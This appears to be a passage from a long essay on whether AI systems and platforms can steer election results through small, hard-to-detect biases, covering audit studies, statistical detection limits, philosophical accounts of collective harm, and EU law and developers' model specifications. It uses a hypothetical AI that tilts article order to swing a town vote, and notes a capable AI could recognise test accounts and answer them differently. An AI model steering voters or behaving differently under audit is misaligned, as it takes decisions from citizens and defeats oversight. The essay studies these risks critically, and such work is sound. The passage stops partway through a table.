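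Other recent audits also found skews in what platforms show people. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an audit by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, who ran 120 test accounts on X during the 2024 US election. Right-leaning accounts gained most from X showing people posts by accounts they don't follow. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) concludes that Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms affect who sees a political advert beyond what the advertiser intended. For example, a campaign may reach more men than women without having asked to.

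Companies' descriptions of their systems aren't always reliable. In *Digital Gatekeeping*, Damião, Reis and colleagues (2025) used automated browsers to ask three search engines questions about the Israel-Palestine conflict. Some of the browsers had first visited 20 news pages. This history changed the results on Google and DuckDuckGo, although both say they limit such personalisation. It had the least effect on Yahoo, which openly says it personalises results.

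Chance makes differences in search results harder to interpret. For *The Matter of Chance* (2021), Urman, Makhortykh and Ulloa had 200 automated browsers on identically configured machines search for US election topics at the same moment in February 2020. Browsers using the same search engine often got different results. An auditor therefore needs many identical accounts to learn how much results vary by chance, and a small deliberate bias could be hard to distinguish from this variation.

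Search results may also be tilted because the available material is. If most of the pages about a candidate are favourable, even a ranking that ignores politics will put mostly favourable pages at the top. Juhi Kulshrestha and colleagues developed a way to separate bias in the material from bias added by the ranking, as described in infoDOCKET's *Quantifying Search Bias* (2017). They applied it to political searches on Twitter and found that both the pool of tweets and the ranking contributed. An outsider can separate the two only with access to the results that the system could have shown but didn't.

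Audits also go out of date as feeds change. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) offers its findings on the 2022 midterm elections as a baseline for judging later versions of the feed. Platforms can cut audits short, too. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to continue until after the January 2025 inauguration, but in November 2024 TikTok improved its detection of automated accounts and they had to stop.

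### Epstein's monitoring project

Robert Epstein ran many of the laboratory experiments on biased rankings. By May 2024, he also had a panel of more than 14,500 registered US voters and had saved over 90 million items, such as search results and YouTube recommendations. Nobody outside the companies would otherwise have a record of most of these items. Epstein is right that researchers have to collect personalised content from real people's computers.

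The dispute is mainly about what the search pages prove. The project began with the 2016 presidential election, when 95 people, 21 of them undecided, let the researchers see their searches. The Outline's *Meet the man trying to catch Google Search at its worst* reports more than 13,000 election-related searches in total. On average, online raters judged the results to be biased in Hillary Clinton's favour. Epstein estimated that this kind of bias could have shifted 2.6 million to 10.4 million votes.

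No one observed those votes. The estimate extrapolates from the laboratory experiments that Epstein published in 2015, according to AlterNet's *Here's the bizarre truth behind the study Trump is using* (2019). The communication researcher Nicholas Diakopoulos told Kruzel, in *Donald Trump wrong on Google manipulating election results* (2019), that the paper gave too little information to say how the calculation worked or whether it was valid.

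Epstein and Robertson's own formula can be used for a rough check. Suppose 80% of the roughly 137 million people who voted in 2016 used the internet and 10% of those were undecided. In the laboratory experiment on Clinton and Trump, support for the favoured candidate grew by 11.5% after one search and 22.6% after three. The gain would then be about 630,000 votes after one search or 1.2 million after three, but only if every undecided internet user saw results as one-sided as those in the laboratory. Reaching 2.6 million would take at least twice as many undecided voters or twice as large an effect.

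Kruzel's experts had other objections. Ryan Singel of Stanford Law School criticised the researchers for asking strangers whether a page was biased without defining bias. The researchers had also discarded the results from Gmail users, which were less biased, because Google might have identified these users and sent them unbiased results. That is possible, but discarding contrary evidence for this reason makes the theory very hard to test. Google told Kruzel that it had never re-ranked or altered results to manipulate political sentiment.

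Epstein's claims have also become stronger. In 2019 he told Kruzel, "I have never said that Google deliberately manipulated the 2016 election." In 2023 he testified to the US Senate that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Clinton "using subliminal techniques". Five months later, he told Texas legislators that Google had flipped hundreds of elections, including the 2020 presidential election. Saved search pages can't establish this, because they contain no information about how anyone voted.

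Another of Epstein's findings does not depend on a judgement about bias. According to the Texas testimony, in May 2024 Google was sending Democrats reminders to register to vote at two and a half times the rate for Republicans. If that is accurate, it resembles the selective reminders that Jonathan Zittrain warned about. But Google might have chosen recipients by some other trait, such as age or location, and only its records could show whether it chose them by their politics.

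### How many people a test needs

Even a perfect experiment would struggle to detect influence large enough to decide a close election. Imagine that researchers could randomly give some people a tilted list and others a balanced one, and then learn how everyone voted. The number of people needed in each group is about

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*².

Here *p* is the candidate's usual share of the vote and *d* is the difference to be detected. The number 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With *p* at 50%, *n* is about 3.9/*d*², so detecting an effect one tenth as large requires 100 times as many people.

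| Difference in support | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 9,800 |
| 0.4 points | 245,000 |
| 0.2 points | 980,000 |
| 1 in 22,000 (the cap for Florida in 2000) | 1.9 billion |

The airport scheme changes 0.2% of votes across the town, which is enough to decide the result. If researchers ran this experiment on all 100,000 voters, with 50,000 in each group, they would have only about a 10% chance of detecting the effect.

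A tilt in what people see is far easier to detect than its effect on how they vote. If the ten airport articles were ordered without regard to their stance, all five favourable ones would come first only once in 252 times. A more careful AI might put the favourable articles first for 55% of readers and the opposing ones first for the other 45%. If always putting one side first moves 2 in 100 readers towards it, this weaker tilt would move a net 0.2 in 100. An auditor would need the votes of about two million people to detect that shift, but only about 780 independently generated pages to detect the tilt in the ordering.

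Auditing what a system displays is therefore much more practical than auditing its effects, but it can't show whether a tilt is intentional.

### What advertisers can't measure

Advertisers face a similar problem even though they can often see who bought what. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 large experiments in which US retailers and financial firms spent a total of $2.8 million on online adverts. In the typical experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so an advertiser might be unable to tell a 50% loss from a 50% profit.

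*On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, uses a typical campaign to explain why. The campaign costs 14 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit, so the adverts must raise average sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. Sales average $7 per person, but most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot, so the standard deviation is $75. An experiment with a million people in each group would usually detect the extra 35 cents, but one with 100,000 in each would miss it 74% of the time.

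The 35 cents equal 0.0047 standard deviations, and the airport scheme's 0.2 points equal 0.004 standard deviations of an evenly split vote. The scheme is therefore slightly harder to detect than a successful advertising campaign. The 2013 version of the paper also draws on David Broockman and Donald Green's experiments with political adverts. If the adverts had no effect, a campaign would need an experiment with about 400,000 people to rule out that the adverts were winning votes at $50 each.

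Better data helps only to some extent. People's past purchases can explain up to about half of the variation in sales, which is as useful as doubling the sample. Data on past voting could help in the same way, but detecting a 0.2-point change would still require hundreds of thousands of people.

Comparing people who saw an advert with people who didn't is even less reliable, because advertisers choose whom to target. In one of Lewis and Rao's examples, an advert pays for itself if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. If viewers were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than non-viewers, that difference would be 600 times the advert's effect. Comparing users of a biased AI with other voters would have the same problem, since the two groups probably differed politically to begin with.

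### The operator's advantage

Lewis and Rao expected the largest web publishers to gain an "informational dividend", because only they have enough users to run reliable experiments. A service with 100 million users can put a million people in each of two groups and leave the other 98% alone. It can repeat the test every week with different orders, reminders or wording. Twitter ran such a comparison for years, and Huszár and colleagues note that the company used it to improve the feed. Outsiders could see the results only because Twitter allowed them to be published.

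An operator might therefore know that a particular ordering sways 0.2% of readers when no one else can find out. It can also try many small changes, keep the ones that work and combine them. Outsiders might be unable to detect any one of these changes even if their combined effect were large enough to decide an election.

The operator's advantage has limits. It can't see how people vote, though it can match users to records of whether they voted, as Facebook's experiments did. It could also show different rankings in different towns and compare the published election results, but that would give a much less precise estimate. An operator that never runs the comparison may not know its own effect, especially when the bias is unintended.

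A guardian AI that most people used every day would have most of the population as its sample. It might also predict individual reactions well enough to need few experiments, so there might be no internal test results for an investigator to find.

### Why no voter can prove it

In the earlier election example, a tilted list raised support for a candidate among undecided voters from 50% to 52%. If the list turned nobody against the candidate, only about 4% of the candidate's supporters in that group (2 in 52) chose the candidate because of the list.

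A civil court typically requires a claim to be more likely true than not. For any one of these supporters, the chance that the list was responsible for their support is about 4%, so each would lose a claim that it was. In general, if support rises from *p* to *q* and nobody stops supporting the candidate, this chance is (*q* − *p*)/*q*. It exceeds one half only if support more than doubles, which is impossible when half the group already supports the candidate.

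The 4% is a minimum because vote totals show only the net change. If the list won over 5 people in 100 but drove away 3, support would still rise from 50% to 52%, but about 10% of the supporters would have been won over by the list.

Asking people wouldn't show whether they had been steered. A voter might remember preferring the other candidate before reading the articles, but people in the laboratory experiments also changed their minds after reading balanced lists. A complaint about the airport scheme would therefore have to rely on evidence about the whole group.

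### What better access could reveal

Complete logs would settle many questions about ranking, timing and availability. They would show who received a voting reminder and who didn't, which no recipient can see. To be useful, they would have to include the options the system considered and left out. If an AI stopped summarising the airport's noise study, a log containing only its answers might not show that anything was missing.

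An investigator can't tell from logs how people would have voted if they had seen something else. Records of the operator's experiments are better for this, and they can also be evidence of intent. If an operator tried ten ways of ordering the items on a page and kept the one that most increased support for an airport, it would be hard to call the effect an accident. But the operator writes these records itself, so an investigator would want to compare them with pages saved by users.

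If outside researchers had access to the operator's experiments, they would also have its sample sizes and could study small effects on clicks or, where records are public, on turnout. They would still miss any influence that reached every group in an experiment equally.

Outside researchers can run experiments, such as those with browser extensions, without the operator's permission. These experiments can estimate what a platform could do, but they can't show whether it is doing it, and they are too small to detect slight effects. The feed experiment by Gauthier and colleagues had 4,965 participants. Split evenly into two groups, a sample of that size could reliably detect only a change of about 4 percentage points or more in a close vote, which is 20 times the size of the airport effect. Browser extensions also usually can't observe what people see in phone apps.

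AI assistants are harder to audit than search engines because they may word every answer differently. Researchers can ask the same question many times and classify the claims, as in the audit of Grok. But a test account has no history of personal conversations for the assistant to draw on. A very capable AI might also recognise test accounts and give them balanced answers. Auditors could check for this by comparing the answers given to test accounts with answers donated by real users.

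## Whether steering a population is wrong when no one is manipulated

Better audits might prove that an AI changed the result of a vote, but they couldn't determine whether it did anything wrong. The airport scheme involves no lies or pressure, so it isn't obvious whom it wrongs, if anyone.

### Benn and Lazar's argument

The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar, who introduced the term stochastic manipulation, considered a version of this question in 2022. They wrote about "automated influence", the use of AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target them with something meant to change their behaviour, such as adverts, recommendations, news feeds or search rankings.

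Benn and Lazar distinguish two kinds of moral criticism. An *interactional* criticism concerns what one party does to another and rests on claims individuals can make for themselves. A slave's claim to freedom is an example, because it binds others whether or not anyone supports it. A *structural* criticism concerns how a practice distributes power, knowledge and resources, as well as effects that are large in total but small for each person. Nobody has an individual right to a particular distribution or total, so a community has to decide together what it wants. Benn and Lazar compare this to a cultural group's campaign for self-determination, which has little value unless others in the group support it.

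Stochastic manipulation rarely sways any one person but noticeably changes a group's behaviour. In their view, it takes advantage of people's failure to coordinate. For example, each shopper who chooses a product with an Amazon Prime badge may benefit, but together these purchases give Amazon more power over retail and can put its competitors out of business.

Benn and Lazar argue that stochastic manipulation does not seriously wrong individuals. They think manipulation is worse when it is more likely to work and when it leads someone to a much worse option. Online influence rarely works on a given person, and that person usually has little at stake. For example, a voter who switches sides almost certainly doesn't change the result, so the switch hardly affects that voter's own life.

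They are more troubled by a few people's unaccountable influence over so many others than by which outcome society ends up with. They also think this influence damages trust, even when it doesn't work. They imagine a country where some citizens might be Cylons, robots that look exactly like humans and that a central controller can reprogram at any time. Even without knowing how many Cylons there were, people could start to doubt whether it was worth debating with their neighbours. Similarly, only the companies know how well their influence works.

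This argument about power would apply even to influence that isn't manipulation, such as sending accurate voting reminders to only one side, so it can cover aggregate steering in general.

### Whether unlikely success means less disrespect

According to Benn and Lazar, manipulating people wrongs them in two ways, by undermining their autonomy and by treating them as subordinates. When an attempt works, it does the same damage to autonomy however unlikely it was to work. But they claim that a successful attempt shows less disrespect if it was less likely to work, and is therefore a less serious wrong.

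Benn and Lazar defend this by arguing that the opposite view has an absurd implication. Suppose an AI manipulates Beth by a method that is almost certain to work. It also tries a weaker method on 25 other people, with a 4% chance of success each, and succeeds only with Carl. Benn and Lazar hold that an attempt that is unlikely to work is almost as wrong when it fails as when it succeeds. So if the AI wrongs Carl as seriously as Beth, it also wrongs the other 24 people almost as seriously, though it had little chance of changing their behaviour and didn't. Since that seems absurd, they conclude that the AI wrongs Carl much less than Beth.

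The weak point is the claim that a failed attempt is nearly as wrong as a successful one. A failed attempt doesn't damage anyone's autonomy, so it can be nearly as wrong only if the wrong is mostly disrespect. Someone who cares mainly about autonomy can say, without absurd consequences, that the AI wrongs Carl about as much as it wrongs Beth, and wrongs the other 24 much less.

Disrespect also probably doesn't always depend on the chance of success. A fraudster who emails a fake invoice to a million people may expect only 100 of them to pay. Each recipient has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling for it, but the fraudster would gladly have cheated them all. The odds are low because the trick is poor, and the fraudster deserves no credit for that. A driver who speeds past a school, by contrast, doesn't want to hit anyone, and slowing down shows more concern for the children. Benn and Lazar's premise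 fits the driver better than the fraudster, so it is more plausible for an AI that shifts votes as a by-product than for one that is trying to shift them.

Someone who deletes the fake invoice does have only a small complaint, but the effect on the whole group of recipients is much more certain than the effect on any one of them. Similarly, the tilted list in the election example gave each undecided voter only a 2% chance of switching, but it was nearly certain to switch about 20,000 of them. An AI that knew this couldn't defend itself by pointing out that it was unlikely to influence any particular voter.

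### The harmless torturers

Derek Parfit argued in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* that an act can be wrong even if it harms nobody, because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* retells Parfit's example of the harmless torturers. A machine with 1,000 settings gives a victim electric shocks, and each of 1,000 torturers turns the dial up by one. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so each torturer can say that his turn made no difference, yet by the last turn the victim is in excruciating pain.

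Nefsky objects that Parfit hasn't explained what puts an act in the set. A torturer could argue that since his turn made no difference, it isn't one of the acts that did the harm. If his turn really was superfluous, we still need to know why belonging to the set makes it wrong.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, replies that not every act in such cases is superfluous. In one of his examples, a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. A customer has only a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, but the order is for 25 chickens, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken raised and killed.

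Kagan thinks the torture machine works in a similar way. Suppose we ask the victim "Are you in pain?" at every setting. The victim would say no at the lowest setting and yes at the highest. If no setting felt any different from the one before, the answer could never change. So at least one turn must change how the victim feels, and each torturer risks making that turn.

In an earlier reply to Kagan, Nefsky argued that there may be no precise triggering point. For example, there may be no exact number of fish at which a lake's population can no longer replenish itself. In *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that only our description is vague. We may not know when to stop calling the population healthy, but each extra fish caught, or every few, makes its prospects slightly worse.

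Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, accepts that Nefsky found serious flaws in Kagan's argument, but concludes that our best theories of vagueness still imply a threshold. However, the victim may not be able to perceive the difference when it is crossed, and if only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing it may do no morally relevant harm.

Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, tries to avoid these disputes by imagining two lotteries. The first gives the victim a random setting from 0 to 999, and the second a random setting from 1 to 1,000. The torturers' excuse assumes that moving up one setting never makes the victim worse off, and that an act is permissible if it is guaranteed not to make the victim worse off. If both assumptions were true, it would be permissible to swap the first lottery for the second, since this only moves each result up by one.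 But the swap just replaces a 1 in 1,000 chance of no pain with a 1 in 1,000 chance of agony, which is clearly worse for the victim, so at least one of the assumptions is false.

Elections largely avoid vagueness because votes are counted exactly. Nefsky's objection matters more for gradual changes, such as people's writing becoming less varied, where no single story makes a culture dull.

But in an election, as in Kagan's butcher example, there may be no single person whose choice changes the outcome. If exactly 25 customers buy a chicken, each of them can prevent the order by not buying, but if 67 do, no single customer can change the number of orders. Likewise, if exactly 201 people switch in the airport vote, each switch is necessary for Yes to win, but if 230 switch, reversing any one of them leaves the result the same. An AI that aimed for a safe margin could therefore truthfully say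 that no single influence changed the result.

It might even know this in advance, and then Kagan's appeal to expected effects wouldn't help. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), also by Chappell, describes a similar doubt that Nefsky takes from Mark Budolfson. Someone who knows about the buffers in a supply chain may be much more confident than the averages suggest that their own purchase won't trigger anything.

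### One agent instead of a thousand

The excuse is much weaker for an AI that exerts all the influence itself. If one torturer turned the dial 1,000 times, nobody would accept the excuse that no single turn made a difference. Parfit introduced his example by contrasting it with torturers who each turned the dial 1,000 times. We can judge such a torturer by the whole series of turns, and the AI by the whole airport scheme, which changed the result even if no single list did.

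The puzzle can return when several AIs are involved. Suppose five companies' assistants all put the favourable articles first, and each leads 60 different people to switch. The total is 300. Without any one assistant it would still be 240, which is enough for Yes to win, so each company can truthfully say that its assistant didn't change the result. Christopher Kutz's account of shared responsibility, which Nefsky discusses, wouldn't cover these companies, because it applies to people who intend to do their part in a joint project.

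Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, suggests instead that an act may help to bring about an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it. This seems right for the five assistants, since No would have won if any two of them had been absent. A guardian AI with no rivals couldn't use the companies' excuse.

But finding one agent responsible for a result doesn't show that the result is bad. Torture is obviously bad for the victim, but about half the town wanted the airport. Under Parfit's principle, acts are wrong when they together harm people, so applying it to the airport scheme requires a reason to think that approving the airport, or approving it in this way, is a harm.

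### Unchecked power

Republican political philosophy (unrelated to the US party) offers a reason to think steering is wrong whatever its result. According to Philip Pettit, its best-known contemporary defender, people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices at will. A standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes. The slave is still unfree because the master could change his mind at any time, which also gives the slave good reason to keep the master happy.

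A guardian AI that could tilt every list in town but never does would resemble the kind master if nobody could stop it. On the republican view, everyone who depends on such an AI is less free, including people whose votes it would never change. This view also makes performative power morally important, since it measures how much a platform could change behaviour rather than how much it does. Benn and Lazar object to unaccountable power in a similar way, although they describe the problem mainly as a lack of legitimacy.

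Other philosophers, such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think freedom depends on how likely interference is. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could easily rule a village but wants only to be left alone. If the giant will certainly never interfere, it seems odd to say he makes the villagers less free. A guardian AI that was reliably averse to meddling would be much like this giant.

A republican could answer that the villagers can't be certain and have no means of keeping the giant gentle. The dispute about a guardian AI therefore depends partly on how binding its non-interference clause is. A clause the AI could drop whenever it wanted would protect people little more than the master's kindness does. The clause would be more like a law if the public could detect violations and stop them.

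This kind of power is hard to check because the obvious solution gives someone else power over it. Benn and Lazar find giving governments the same access to people's digital lives even less attractive than leaving that access with technology companies. They also worry that rules requiring platforms to promote reliable information would strengthen the companies that apply them. They conclude that society has to find new forms of collective self-government, but don't say what these would be.

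### What the sceptics get right

Every way of ordering information, even alphabetically, has some collective effect, so having an effect can't be wrong in itself. Benn and Lazar accept that people would be lost online without some system to select things for them. Critics of steering therefore need to object to something more specific than influence.

Critics can also exaggerate how much control these systems have over people. White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, rejects what he calls the control argument, that apps and adverts capture people's attention automatically, without their being able to prevent it, and that this loss of control harms them. He cites psychological research showing that past experience, motives and values also affect attention, so it doesn't divide neatly into what we choose to notice and what grabs us. Judging by clicks, targeted adverts also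 mostly fail. The first banner adverts in 1994 had a click rate of 44%, compared with less than 1% today, and a 2009 study found that about 8% of users were responsible for 85% of clicks.

This is good evidence against the idea that technology companies control individuals' behaviour. It is much weaker evidence against stochastic manipulation, which by definition has little chance of working on any given person. Clicks also don't show whether an advert changed the opinion of someone who saw it but didn't click.

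White himself thinks that automated influence harms society, but he explains the harm differently, using C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value collapse*. For example, someone who starts counting steps to improve their health may come to care mainly about their step count. They could still pay attention to sleep and diet, but they are less motivated to. If millions of people adopt the same simple measure, whoever chose it has influenced what a population values without controlling anyone.

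If people's choices remain their own, sceptics can argue that the combined result is legitimate. Robert Nozick made this kind of argument about wealth in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a million basketball fans who each pay an extra 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, which makes Chamberlain $250,000 richer. Nozick argued that if the original distribution of money was just and every fan paid freely, the new distribution is just too. A sceptic might likewise say that if every voter read accurate articles and voted freely, the town legitimately approved its airport.

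The argument works fairly well for many markets. No brand has a right to its customers, and 20,000 customers who switch to another brand and like it just as much have little to complain about. The argument works less well if the switch destroys competition, because other shoppers then lose options without having agreed to it.

For votes, the argument has a more basic problem, because freedom of choice can't justify letting the AI pick the result. If the AI had listed the opposing articles first, the voters would have chosen just as freely, but No would have won. Suppose a mayor set the order of names on the ballot and always put her own first. Everyone could still vote for whomever they liked, but few people would think her entitled to that advantage.

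A sceptic might reply that chance also affects elections. Rain on polling day may keep more of one party's supporters at home, and people generally accept the result. But rain doesn't give anyone control over who wins. An unintended bias in an AI is somewhere between the rain and what the mayor does. Nobody is using it to win, but it may favour the same side in every election, and its operator can correct it after finding out. Leaving it in place on purpose would be much closer to what the mayor does.

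### Two test cases

Suppose a town's only bridge is jammed every morning. An AI that suggests when to leave for work starts shifting each person's departure by a few minutes to spread out the traffic. Everyone's journey becomes ten minutes shorter, and everyone would approve if they knew. The AI has deliberately changed a collective result, but nobody has a complaint about the effect. Parfit's principle would support the change, because the suggestions together benefit people.

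A republican might still point out that the AI could just as easily have kept the bridge clear for one neighbourhood. That justifies putting a check on the AI, but it is a poor reason to object to the new departure times. The case suggests that steering isn't wrong in itself, but it doesn't give an AI permission to steer whenever it predicts that everyone would approve. The prediction could be wrong, and if it is right, asking people first should be easy.

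Suppose the town is evenly split over the airport, and its supporters would gain exactly as much as its opponents would lose. The AI tilts its list and Yes wins. On Kagan's approach, an act is wrong when its expected harm outweighs its expected benefit, and here the two are equal. By Benn and Lazar's reasoning, each voter has only a small individual complaint. Either result would have been acceptable under the argument from free choice.

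Yet the AI's influence seems far more objectionable here than on the bridge. The town held a vote to settle its disagreement, and each person was meant to have one vote. By switching just over 200 votes, the AI had more say than any resident. The airport's supporters have the same complaint as its opponents, though they are less likely to make it. Benn and Lazar's account and the republican account can explain this complaint better than the others because they focus on who has the power to decide.

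Someone who judges acts only by their consequences could also count the damage to public trust if people found out. But then the scheme would be less objectionable the better the AI hid it, even though hiding it seems to make it more objectionable.

Many real cases fall between these two. Most people on a social network might welcome fewer hostile posts, for example, but politicians who win support by being hostile would object, and so might their voters. An AI that made this change couldn't say everyone had agreed to it, so it would need some other authority to act.

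## Rules that protect populations as well as persons

Lawmakers and AI companies have written rules that mention groups, elections or society as a whole. Most of these rules still depend on what happens to individuals, and the others don't make clear how much collective influence is too much.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. The ban applies when a system meets several conditions together:

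- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to materially distort the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons".
- It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, which leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm to someone or to a group, or is reasonably likely to.

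The article may not protect a population as a whole, even though it refers to "a group of persons". In the earlier election with 10 million voters, a tilted list of articles leads 20,000 people to vote for A instead of B. Those people made a different decision, but it is much harder to show that anyone's ability to decide was appreciably impaired, because every reader had accurate articles from both sides. One could argue that the ability of the whole group was impaired, since its votes shifted predictably with the order of the list. But a court might well look for impairment in each of the million undecided voters, because each makes a separate decision.

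It would also have to find significant harm, and the election loss suffered by B's supporters may not count, since every election has losers. Selective reminders to vote are less likely to fall under the ban, because a true reminder deceives nobody.

In 2021, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha distinguished three kinds of harm. A hiring program that wrongly rejects one applicant causes *individual* harm. If it marks down everyone with a foreign name, it causes *collective* harm, which is roughly the sum of the harms to the group's members. *Societal* harm damages an interest that everyone shares, such as fair elections, and it can be serious even if no individual is harmed much. Article 5(1)(a) covers individual and collective harm fairly well, but the harm from swaying an election is mostly societal.

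Smuha looked to environmental law for remedies because pollution, too, often does a little damage to everyone. She proposed impact assessments open to public comment, independent monitoring, and a right to go to court without proving personal harm. That right would matter a great deal, since no voter could show that a list had probably changed their own vote.

### The Digital Services Act's duty to look for risks

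The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closer to having a population-level clause. Article 34 requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the *systemic risks* their services pose to society, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. The rule covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 35 requires them to reduce these risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, with regard for freedom of expression.

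Companies must repeat the assessment every year and before they introduce a feature likely to affect the risks. Nobody has to prove that a person was manipulated or that the company intended any effect, so the duty can cover both deliberate steering and unintended side effects.

However, neither article sets a limit. A company that found its ranking had moved an election by 0.4 points would have to decide for itself, at least at first, whether that was a negative effect and what to do about it. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections are more specific, but they don't set a numerical limit either. They recommend, for example, that platforms give users meaningful choices over their feeds and regularly assess what their recommendation systems do.

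The annual reports on these risks have not filled the gap so far. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) published the second report in July and listed effects on elections among the most prominent and recurrent risks. The Board describes what companies do about such risks but does not call any of it good practice, and it states that the report neither gives guidance on compliance nor judges whether anyone has complied. It expects later editions to identify best practices.

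Much of the Board's evidence comes from the companies' own published assessments of 23 platforms and two search engines. The Board also used independent audits and material from researchers and civil-society groups. But outside groups can hardly correct a company's estimate of a small effect without its data.

The duty also applies only to platforms and search engines above a certain size, so a guardian AI that was neither could influence every voter in Europe without having to file an assessment.

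### Whether small AI biases fall between the two laws

Tsirtsis and colleagues found that language models slant the posts they edit, and argue that neither law is likely to prevent the harm this could cause. The AI Act took effect in August 2024, although they describe it as not yet in force. Its rules apply in stages. The duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began in August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

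Tsirtsis and colleagues' argument about the AI Act concerns these later stages, not the ban on manipulation. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they tested their models, but it is unclear whether they have to test whether a model biases the posts it edits. Developers of the largest models must also reduce systemic risks, which the AI Act defines separately from the DSA. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that a slight bias would count as a systemic risk, because the Act's examples are more serious, such as illegal content or disinformation that spreads widely.

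The Act classifies systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election" as high-risk. A tool for polishing posts isn't intended for that, and an operator who secretly meant it to influence an election would be unlikely to say so in the documentation. Even high-risk systems aren't banned, but their developers have to manage risks, test for bias and allow human oversight.

A duty to label AI-generated text would not help much either. It covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, but not if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

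Tsirtsis and colleagues are also doubtful about the DSA because they think judges might not treat biased edits as a systemic risk, partly because the edits need not be false or misleading. This seems too pessimistic. Article 34 covers foreseeable negative effects on elections, and a list of true articles could have such an effect if its order favored one side.

Their other, stronger reason is that a duty to correct a measurable tilt in what people see would be much easier to enforce than one that requires proof of an effect on public debate or votes. Nobody has yet shown that such edits have that effect. Small effects are extremely hard to detect, so if regulators wait for an experiment that shows one, the duty will rarely apply to them.

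Enforcement is uncertain even where the law is clear. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a report that every platform had withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to help fund an independent body that would give researchers data access. The EU fined X €120 million in 2025 for the first confirmed breaches of the DSA.

### What AI developers ask of their models

AI companies also write rules for their own models, and some mention scale. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, commits OpenAI not to allow their use for "targeted or scaled" exclusion or manipulation, or for eroding participation in civic processes. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared this version with the October 2026 version and found these commitments unchanged.

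The word "scaled" shows that OpenAI had large numbers of people in mind. But the rule might still not cover the tilted list, which may not count as manipulation at any scale. The part about civic participation protects a collective good directly. It would cover a scheme to keep people from voting, though perhaps not one that reminds only A's supporters to vote.

A more detailed rule in the 2025 version forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, but allows political content for a broad audience. This is sensible for a model that writes speeches on request, but almost the opposite of what would prevent aggregate steering, since the tilted list goes to the broadest possible audience. Each speech would also comply with the rule if a model wrote slightly better speeches for A than for B.

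The same document has a better test for availability. The assistant should not avoid topics in a way that, "if repeated at scale", may shut some viewpoints out of public life. An AI that stopped summarising the airport's noise study would arguably fail this test, even if nobody could show that any particular person needed the summary.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the company reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. One of them is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz quotes a passage that warns against a model privately deciding "what future society should choose". This applies to deliberate steering, however small the influence on each person, and doesn't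 require anyone to measure a result. It doesn't apply to influence that is only a by-product of how a model behaves, such as a preference for short articles, because the model isn't deciding anything about society.

Anthropic relies more on its models' judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values the company wants its Claude models to have, acknowledges that clear rules make violations easier to identify. It still generally favours good values and judgement, because rules often fail to anticipate every situation. It also notes that Claude deals with people on a massive scale and that copies of the same model tend to make the same choices, so the effects of a consistent mistake add up. It asks Claude to take special care not to damage the structures that support public discussion and self-government.

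Claude's constitution identifies the problem well, and judgement could cover cases its drafters did not foresee. But the constitution gives no measure of how much influence is too much, so an outsider who found a tilt of 0.2 points could not tell whether Claude had violated it.

### A majority veto

Goertzel gave his imaginary AI nanny a rule about collective results. The nanny is strongly inhibited from doing anything whose "result" a strong majority of humans would object to if they heard of the plan beforehand.

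The rule would stop some abuses that a person-level clause would miss. It would forbid the nanny from quietly moving everyone onto a diet that nearly everyone would hate, even if the nanny never pressured anybody. It would also let the nanny spread out the traffic on a jammed bridge.

The rule works badly for elections, however. About half the voters want A to win, so no strong majority opposes that result, and the rule allows the nanny to tilt the list. Closer elections are easier to steer, and a strong majority is less likely to object to either winner. Another problem in the airport vote is that the rule refers to humans in general, most of whom have never heard of the town.

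One could read "result" more broadly, to include the fact that an AI chose the winner. A strong majority might well oppose that, including many of A's supporters. The rule would then forbid the tilted list, but its wording lets the nanny choose the reading. The nanny also has to predict what people would think if they knew. If it told them in advance, they could object without anyone having to rely on its prediction.

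### Five clauses for one election

A drafter who wants something more precise has at least five options. The table applies each to the election example, where the tilted list changes the margin by 40,000 votes if no clause is in force.

| Clause | What it requires | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|
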